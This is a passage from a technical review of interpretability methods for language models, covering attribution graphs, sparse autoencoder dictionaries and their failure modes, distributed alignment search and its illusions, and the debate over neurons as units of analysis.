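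Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. But their interventions keep attention patterns frozen, as the graph does, so they miss effects that pass through changes in attention. Direct effects between features are also almost certain to agree with the graph, because both follow the same fixed weights, so only the indirect effects and the effects on the output are a proper test of the graph.

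The strength of the interventions is another reason for caution. Setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. When they applied the same perturbation to the replacement model and the original model, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers.

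### Reconstruction error and rare concepts

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct "dark matter". How much it matters depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On a more common scale, where 0% means deleting the activations and 100% means leaving them intact, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. Deleting a layer's residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on that scale.

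In an attribution graph, an error node can influence features but has no inputs, so tracing stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Patching an error node could show that it matters, but it wouldn't identify what concept it represents.

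Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing from a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text with whether the dictionary had a feature for each. A dictionary with $N$ working features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in $N$ tokens. A dictionary would therefore need roughly a billion working features to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, because about 65% of its features were dead, meaning they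 never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Training data is also a limit, since such a concept would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used for GPT-4's dictionary.

Better training can reduce the compute wasted on dead features, and only 7% of the features in GPT-4's dictionary were dead. But larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature from every layer of Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did.

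A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still capture the information through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" could together identify New York City. But patching either one would also affect other cities, and a researcher might not recognise the concept at all.

A feature can also be important because it is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question. These features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the default features were suppressed. An attribution graph shows only active features, so it leaves these out unless the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

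### Absorption and splitting

The sparsity penalty can also keep a learned feature from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose one feature represents US cities and another represents New York. A sentence about New York should activate both, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the New York feature's direction also includes the "US city" part, the dictionary can reconstruct the same activation with that feature alone, for a penalty of only $\lambda$. The US cities feature then effectively represents US cities except New York.

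In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role, and the general feature stays off where it should be active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that a feature for words beginning with S could stay off on a word such as "short" because a feature for that word had taken over its role. Absorption creates false negatives in localization that exact patching can't correct. If a feature for US cities is inactive on a New York prompt, ablating it changes nothing, even if the model relies on New York being a US city.

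Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a San Francisco feature has an average effect of 1.1 and eleven narrower features each replace it on an equal share of prompts, each has an average effect of 0.1 across all prompts. A cutoff of 0.2 would keep the original feature and discard all eleven replacements.

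Ameisen and colleagues looked for feature splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using twelve prompts that the model completed with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping related features by hand helps, but it takes time, and another researcher might group them differently. Splitting could also help explain Li and Subramani's finding on indirect object identification (IOI), where the dictionary features shared by all examples weren't the ones that determined the name.

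A smaller dictionary splits fewer concepts into several features, but it misses more concepts. Researchers have tried nested dictionaries, in which the first features must give a usable reconstruction on their own and later ones add detail. This makes a dictionary more likely to keep broad features as well as narrow ones.

### Training data, random seeds and readable features

Dictionaries also depend on their training text. Templeton and colleagues used ordinary text without conversations between a user and an assistant, although Sonnet is mainly used for conversation. Some features still worked well outside the training data, and many responded to images as well as text. But how often a concept appears in the training text is linked to whether the dictionary includes it, which suggests that different text would produce features for different rare concepts. For Gemma 3's chat models, McDougall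 and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the dictionaries on the models' own replies.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and varied only the random seed. About 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Two researchers studying the same question in the same model could therefore get different components before running any patches. Training several dictionaries would show which features recur, but it would multiply the training compute, already the largest share of the total.

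A readable feature does not show that the dictionary has found something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common automated scores fail to separate dictionaries for trained models from dictionaries for models with random weights. A feature can be easy to describe because the input text has structure, even if the model does nothing useful with that structure. Interventions such as the swap from Texas to California are therefore much stronger evidence than labels.

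### Missing attention, and attempts to add it

Freezing attention makes the graph's edges linear, but the graph then doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a story that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the answer, but it omits the more interesting step, in which an induction head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt".

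When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose between three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph also traced the answer "B" to features on option B but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Path patching can test such steps because it lets a researcher patch a head's query or key, so on prompts like these it explains more than the graph method, which is newer and takes more compute.

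A natural extension is to divide each attention score among pairs of features. Ignoring normalisation and constant terms, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\,f_j(k)\; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j$$

where $f_i$ and $d_i$ are a feature's value and direction, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. A large term could show that "the current word is Aunt" at one position matches "the previous word was Aunt" at another. With 100 active features at each position, however, every head has 10,000 terms for every pair of tokens.

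*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added attributions of this kind to attribution graphs. Other work replaces the attention block itself, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP block. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) describes a layer of many small heads, only a few of them active at a time, trained to reproduce an attention block's output. Both approaches address the omission directly, but a trained replacement requires additional training and introduces its own reconstruction error.

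### Ranking the features

A researcher with a dictionary still has to find the features that matter for a behaviour. Templeton and colleagues measured up to 300 active features per token at one layer, so ablating each one on a 20-token prompt could take 6,000 forward passes. They often used attribution patching to shortlist features first. As a check, they ablated every active feature in their case studies, and the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.8.

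That is clearly lower than the correlation above 0.999 that Zhang and Wang found for dictionary features in GPT-2 small. Sonnet is much larger, and setting a feature to zero may be a larger change than swapping in its value from a matched prompt. Either could make the linear estimate less accurate.

The errors of the two methods add up. Suppose an effect of 3.0 passes through one layer, and the dictionary's features carry 2.4 of it, leaving 0.6 in the reconstruction error. If the shortlist then misses features worth 0.4, the researcher finds features that account for 2.0. Exact patching of every active feature could recover the 0.4, but not the 0.6 in the reconstruction error.

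The edges in an attribution graph are exact for the frozen replacement model, so they have no gradient error there. The error returns when the graph is used to explain the real model, where attention and normalisation respond to every change.

### Evidence on usefulness

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the best early case for using features in circuits. They built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, kept the reconstruction errors as separate nodes, and ranked all the nodes with attribution patching or integrated gradients. As a practical test, they trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely on gender.

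Someone then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy at identifying professions rose from about 62% to 88%, and to 93% after further training. The correction didn't require examples of female professors or male nurses, which a supervised method would normally need. However, the main model was Pythia-70M, and the unwanted cue was easy for a person to recognise.

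Later comparisons on simpler tasks were less favourable. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Classifiers that used a few dictionary features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Training the dictionaries on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

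Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They chose conditions that should have favoured dictionaries, such as scarce or mislabelled data, but found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept, and simple prompting beat sparse autoencoders by a wide margin.

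These benchmarks test whether a dictionary can detect or produce a concept that the researcher has already named and can illustrate with examples, which gives supervised methods an obvious advantage. Templeton and colleagues argue for dictionaries because they can reveal concepts that no one thought to look for, and because a probe needs a new dataset for each concept. In a few of their case studies, dictionary features also steered Sonnet more successfully than directions computed from the same few examples.

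Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is more relevant to localization because, besides circuits, it tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary activation dimensions, and a supervised method did best. This weakens the claim that these features are better units for locating a mechanism, at least when the researcher can specify the variable in advance.

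*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures and found that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity didn't reliably improve practical performance. A larger training budget could therefore produce a dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately but is no more useful for finding mechanisms.

Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 that December, for studying jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now more interested in using existing sparse autoencoders to debug strange behaviour than in new kinds. Their list of open problems includes measuring how much a dictionary misses and how much this matters in practice.

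## Distributed mechanisms and the choice of unit

Suppose 1,000 neurons each supply 0.1% of a behaviour, and their effects add up. A researcher who ranks the neurons and verifies the top 50 has explained 5% of the behaviour. A better ranking wouldn't help, because any other 50 would also explain 5%. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.1% of the logit difference is 0.0036, which most researchers would dismiss as noise even if they had measured it exactly.

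This is a distributed mechanism. It can look like a redundant one, because removing a single part changes little in either case, but the two respond differently to larger interventions. The table compares both with a mechanism that depends on one neuron. In the redundant mechanism, any one of the 1,000 neurons is sufficient on its own.

| Test | Distributed | Redundant | One neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
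| Ablate one participating neuron | 0.1% | 0 | 100% |
| Add up all the single effects | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Ablate the top 50 together | 5% | 0 | 100% |
| Ablate a random half of all neurons | about 50% | 0 | 0 or 100% |

Random halves can also show how widely a behaviour is spread. If $m$ neurons share an additive effect equally, the average loss is 50% whatever $m$ is, but the standard deviation across random halves is $50\%/\sqrt{m}$, which is 50 percentage points for one neuron, 25 for four and 1.6 for 1,000. A few dozen runs could roughly estimate how many neurons take part without identifying any of them, although interactions between neurons would distort the estimate.

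Attribution patching should work fairly well on a distributed mechanism, because its linear estimate is most accurate for small changes. It misses parts of the mechanism mostly because researchers keep only the neurons ranked above a cutoff. Patching the top 1,000 neurons together on 100 prompt pairs takes 100 runs, compared with 100,000 to verify each neuron separately. But the ranking must first separate those 1,000 from the rest of the model, and small estimation errors can easily obscure effects of 0.1%.

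The share of the total effect that a shortlist misses depends on how quickly effects shrink down the ranking. If the second neuron has half the effect of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on, the top 50 of 1,000 neurons carry 60% of the total, compared with 5% if all the effects were equal. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

### The same mechanism in different units

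A mechanism can be distributed when measured in one unit and concentrated when measured in another. Suppose a model represents "the subject is plural" by raising 1,000 neurons by the same small amount, and later layers use the sum. In the neuron basis, each neuron carries 0.1% of the effect. But the same change shifts the activation vector along a single direction $d$, in which each of the 1,000 neurons has a weight of $1/\sqrt{1000}$. Patching only the part of the activation that lies along $d$ transfers the whole effect, so a researcher who uses directions as units finds one component.

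In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued for sparse dictionaries and defined features in this way, as weightings of neurons. A dictionary feature that matched $d$ would likewise turn 1,000 small effects into one large one.

The choice of unit can also make a concentrated mechanism look distributed. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP block has 14,336 neurons, and a matrix called the down-projection converts their activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. A single neuron usually changes all 4,096. If a researcher treats each output number as a component, a mechanism that depends on one neuron looks like thousands of small contributions.

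Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons between dictionaries and neurons had treated MLP outputs as the neurons, which made circuits in the model's own units look far more distributed than they were.

The claim that a mechanism lies along a single direction can also be empty. For any one prompt pair, the difference between the two activation vectors is itself a direction, and patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole layer. The claim is informative only if the same direction works on many other prompts.

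### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search uses training to look for such a direction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues described it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024). The researcher first names a variable the model might compute. For IOI, this could be whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

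The researcher then works out how the model's answer should change if that variable changed. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name came second, so the model should answer with the first name, "Mary". In "When Sarah and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", the repeated name came first. If the researcher copies only this variable from the Sarah sentence into the Mary sentence, the model should answer with the second name in the Mary sentence, "John". "John" is not the correct answer to either original sentence, so the test is harder to pass by copying over a whole answer.

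The search then learns which subspace, meaning a set of one or more directions, to copy:

$$h' = h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b), \qquad \min_R \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y^* \mid h \leftarrow h')\big]$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the receiving and source prompts, and $y^*$ is the answer the swap should produce. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Training adjusts $R$ while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then counts how often the patched model gives $y^*$ on new prompts.

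The original study used small reasoning tasks, but the method also works on larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of judging whether a price fell within a given range. The study found subspaces for two true-or-false variables: whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, distributed alignment search was the supervised method that beat dictionary features at locating variables.

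Each combination of layer and token position needs its own training run. With 1,000 prompt pairs and five passes through the data, training at one location takes the equivalent of about 20,000 forward passes, so searching 32 layers at five positions takes 3.2 million. Exact patching of the whole residual stream at the same 160 locations on 100 prompt pairs takes 16,000 patched runs. Training also requires an expected answer for every swap, so the search can only find variables that someone has already thought of.

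### The interpretability illusion

Training searches for any direction that produces the right answer, so it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023).

Their argument uses two directions. Direction $u$ is disconnected: the activation along it varies with the variable, but no later layer uses it. Direction $w$ is dormant: the activation along it is zero on every normal prompt, but changing it would change the output. Suppose the activation is $-u$ on the receiving prompt and $+u$ on the source prompt. Patching the whole activation doesn't change the output, because no later layer uses $u$.

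Now suppose the search learns the direction halfway between them, $r = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the prompts is $2u$, and the part of it along $r$ is

$$r\,(r^\top 2u) = \sqrt{2}\,r = u + w$$

Adding $u + w$ to $-u$ leaves $w$. The patch has read the variable from $u, which has no effect on the output, and written it to $w$, which is normally inactive. The output changes as predicted, although the model never computes its answer this way.

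MLP activations are especially prone to this. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per block, but the down-projection produces only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found that patching along one direction in one of the model's MLP blocks shifted the IOI answer, even though patching the whole block did little. They considered another case, in the residual stream, genuine because it fitted the circuit people had worked out by hand.

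In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions.

The whole-block test isn't conclusive on its own, because two directions that the model really uses can cancel, like the opposing neurons in a block search. A subspace that has more effect than the component containing it is therefore a good reason to test the result further before rejecting it. For an MLP block, one further test takes little compute. The researcher removes the part of the direction that the down-projection maps to zero and patches again. In the example above, removing $u$ leaves only $w$, which is zero on both prompts, so the effect disappears.

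In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations, to produce four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered a model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. A direction that produces one behaviour in an experiment may therefore produce another at a different strength or when combined with other directions. Because Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, his results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with directions that a model learned by itself.

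### Small circuits of neurons

Several results described earlier suggest that a few components often produce much of an effect. In Vig and colleagues' study, ten attention heads had as large a gender effect as all 144, and in Ahmad and colleagues' models, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false verdict. Arora and colleagues tested whether whole circuits could be equally compact.

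They studied subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A typical pair of prompts was "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". For each of four sentence templates, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. They counted a neuron separately at each token position.

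With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of dictionary features. Switching to relevance patching closed the gap. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly the whole behaviour, and removing them eliminated it. The model has 458,752 neurons at every position, so this is less than 0.05% of them. Using neurons also required no dictionary training.

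The comparison is reasonably fair to dictionaries. Arora and colleagues used both attribution methods on both units, and they let dictionary circuits include the reconstruction error as a component. They saw the same pattern when they ranked neurons without matched prompts, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion. But they used only one existing set of dictionaries for the Llama model, so a better dictionary could still outperform neurons.

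The task also favours small circuits. The circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural, because the average values supply whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. And a circuit of 200 neurons isn't necessarily a simple explanation. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections, they needed about 100,000 of them among the top 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

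They then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

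On 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that one neuron can have a large and specific effect, and the researchers obtained it without training a transcoder. The other 234 neurons in the Texas circuit have no comparable explanation, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

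The threshold also limits what the Texas result can show. To be included in the circuit, a neuron had to account for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five answers. If 1,000 neurons had each accounted for 0.1%, the circuit would have been empty. The method can show that some neurons have large effects, but it can't rule out that many small effects add up to something important.

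A small circuit is also not necessarily the only one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that few neurons recur across examples of a task. It also compared the neuron circuits from two attribution methods, and their average overlap was 0.16, even lower than the 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks.

### Factual recall

Facts appear to be more spread out. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to five early MLP layers, which contain about 51,000 neurons, but couldn't explain neuron by neuron how those layers do it. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found several separate mechanisms whose effects add together. When a model is asked which country the Colosseum is in, some attention heads raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Rome"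 and "Italy", while others raise the scores of country names. "Italy" scores highest because both groups raise it.

In their post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite both studies among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. They confirm that a researcher usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but they find that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can be distributed across many neurons and still be interpretable.

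The number of neurons a researcher must remove to make a model answer wrongly is hard to interpret as a measure of how distributed a mechanism is, because the answer changes only when the right answer loses its lead. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and each neuron contributes 0.1, the researcher has to remove more than 30 neurons. If it leads by 0.5, six are enough, though the mechanism could be equally distributed in both cases. Needing many removals could also indicate redundancy, and measuring the logit difference after each removal would help distinguish redundancy from many small contributions.

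Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its inputs are unrelated, but its output makes "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different parts of a model.

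If neurons are readable, researchers can study a distributed mechanism by grouping neurons with related meanings and ablating each group in a single run per prompt, but the labels have to be good enough to identify the right neurons. The existing automated description of the "John" neuron covers only when it activates and doesn't mention John, so a search for the relevant label would have missed the neuron.

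### The case for native neurons

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a broader argument in autumn 2026. They dispute the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Under that explanation, called superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving unrelated features overlapping sets of neurons. Superposition is the main reason for training a dictionary with many more features than the model has neurons.

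In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He writes that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

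He argues that much of what remains comes from neurons whose original function has broadened. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

Neurons in recent language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles gives a higher share of single-job units than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two single-job units. Cammarata also notes that the percentages depend on how much weight the audit gives to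 weak activations and on what counts as one job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one causal role or one role that far outweighed the others.

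They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. In the range where a neuron was strongly active, activations simulated from its description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

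The first test is fairly easy to pass, because a random passage rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. A label such as "Colorado" could pass even if the neuron also responds to Utah. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations.

An average loss can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.0, and removing weak activations leaves 99% of tokens unaffected but raises the loss on the remaining 1% by 5.8. The right token becomes about 330 times less likely in those cases, but the average loss rises by only 2.9%. Those failures could result from removing a mechanism made of many weak activations.

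### What the sceptics found

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per token. In every family of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
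| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, both well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in their model. Part of the difference arises because their test excluded an extra expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it kept about 18% of the active neurons in the model Tigges and colleagues had tested under the original rule, or 12% with a more efficient ranking.

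The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since each expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post leaves the same check on Goodfire's model for later work.

A count of 286,000 neurons per token is compatible with a subject-verb circuit of 200. The first covers everything the model needs to predict the next token almost as well as before, including the topic, style and grammar, while the second covers a single contrast between two prompts. The 2.9% limit is also stricter for larger models in absolute terms, because they start with a lower loss. The result suggests that a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is readable. The result doesn't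 test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which is about what neurons mean, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study for that.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the image model AlexNet, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than individual neurons did. This is evidence against using neurons as the unit of explanation, but AlexNet dates from 2012, so the result also fits Cammarata's view that older architectures produced messier neurons.

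Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, where overlapping features would interfere too much with one another's computations. She also points out that the weight-decomposition method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* yielded fewer active MLP subcomponents than the model has neurons, although one would expect more under superposition.

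### Why researchers adopted dictionaries

In 2023 the evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis looked strong. Cammarata recalls that in *Towards Monosemanticity* the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that his own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers now disagree about whether those scores reflected the neurons or the tools.

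Weak tools explain at least part of it. Researchers mostly described neurons by the text that activates them, which would have made the "John" neuron look incoherent. They also compared dictionaries with MLP outputs instead of neuron activations and used a noisier attribution method. Arora and colleagues also note that Ameisen and colleagues never tested their own tracing method with neurons in place of transcoder features, so nobody knows how much the transcoder added.

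Researchers were also too quick to infer from polysemantic neurons that they needed large dictionaries, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features that point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons. Rotating the axes would separate the features, so a dictionary with many extra features would be unnecessary.

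The models have changed too. *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small one-layer transformer, and GPT-2 small has an older kind of MLP block than current models. In newer blocks, each neuron multiplies two signals, one of which acts as a gate. Arora and colleagues suggest that this change may have let models fit in more features while keeping activations sparse. If so, neurons in the models studied in 2023 may really have been harder to use. Running the 2026 tools on those models would help separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the models.

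For MLP blocks in current models, neurons are a reasonable first choice, especially for researchers who lack the compute to train a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons selected without any training steered models about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The case for neurons doesn't extend to the residual stream or the outputs of attention heads. An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the individual numbers in the residual stream lack. Researchers who want to divide the residual stream into meaningful parts therefore still need learned directions or a dictionary.

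## Which behaviours, prompts and models get studied

Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a model before they score any component. Activation patching limits all three choices because it needs an answer short enough to score, closely matched prompts and a model that usually gets the answer right.

### What patching requires of a task

Patching copies activations from one token position to the same position in another prompt, so the two prompts normally need the same number of tokens. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which examines how Gemma-2-2B learns a task from examples in its prompt, kept the token count of every example fixed when corrupting it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that generates corrupted prompts automatically and discards pairs whose token counts differ. The toolkit also flags pairs whose prompts have the same answer, because they give attribution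 patching no signal.

Names, years and singular nouns are easy to swap under these rules, but most tasks people give language models don't allow such easy swaps. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) investigated why GPT-Neo-125M sometimes recites its training text, an open-ended behaviour that took much work to prepare for study. From about 16 million Wikipedia passages, they kept the 4,047 that the model continued perfectly for 50 tokens. They then shortened each passage's opening until the model stopped reciting, which reduced the behaviour to the choice of one token.

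They built two sets of pairs around that token. One set compared different passages, to find what starts a recitation. The other compared the same passage followed by either the memorised token or the model's own choice, to find what continues it. Circuits from the first set could both start and continue a recitation, while circuits from the second could only continue one. A researcher who had built only the second set would have missed how recitation starts.

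Recent method papers mostly avoid this work by reusing a few templated tasks. The table lists seven papers from 2025 and 2026, including *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026).

| Paper | Tasks | Models include |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Barez | IOI, arithmetic, two sets of exam questions | GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B |
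| Chen and colleagues | IOI, greater-than, grammatical agreement | GPT-2 small |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | IOI, addition, Boolean logic, object colours, two sets of science questions | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B |
| Rai, Geva and Yao | IOI, addition, entity binding, sequence completion | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Wu and colleagues | IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, two coding tasks | GPT-2 small and XL, Pythia-160M and 2.8B |
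| *Beyond Patching* | twelve, including IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M |
| Zhang and colleagues | IOI, subject-verb agreement, factual recall | five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters |

All seven papers use indirect object identification (IOI), four use grammatical agreement and three use greater-than. Six include a GPT-2 model, counting Zhang and colleagues, who use one as an illustration. All seven score a prediction at a single position. The papers aren't a random sample. Shared tasks make methods easier to compare, but they provide little evidence of how the methods perform elsewhere.

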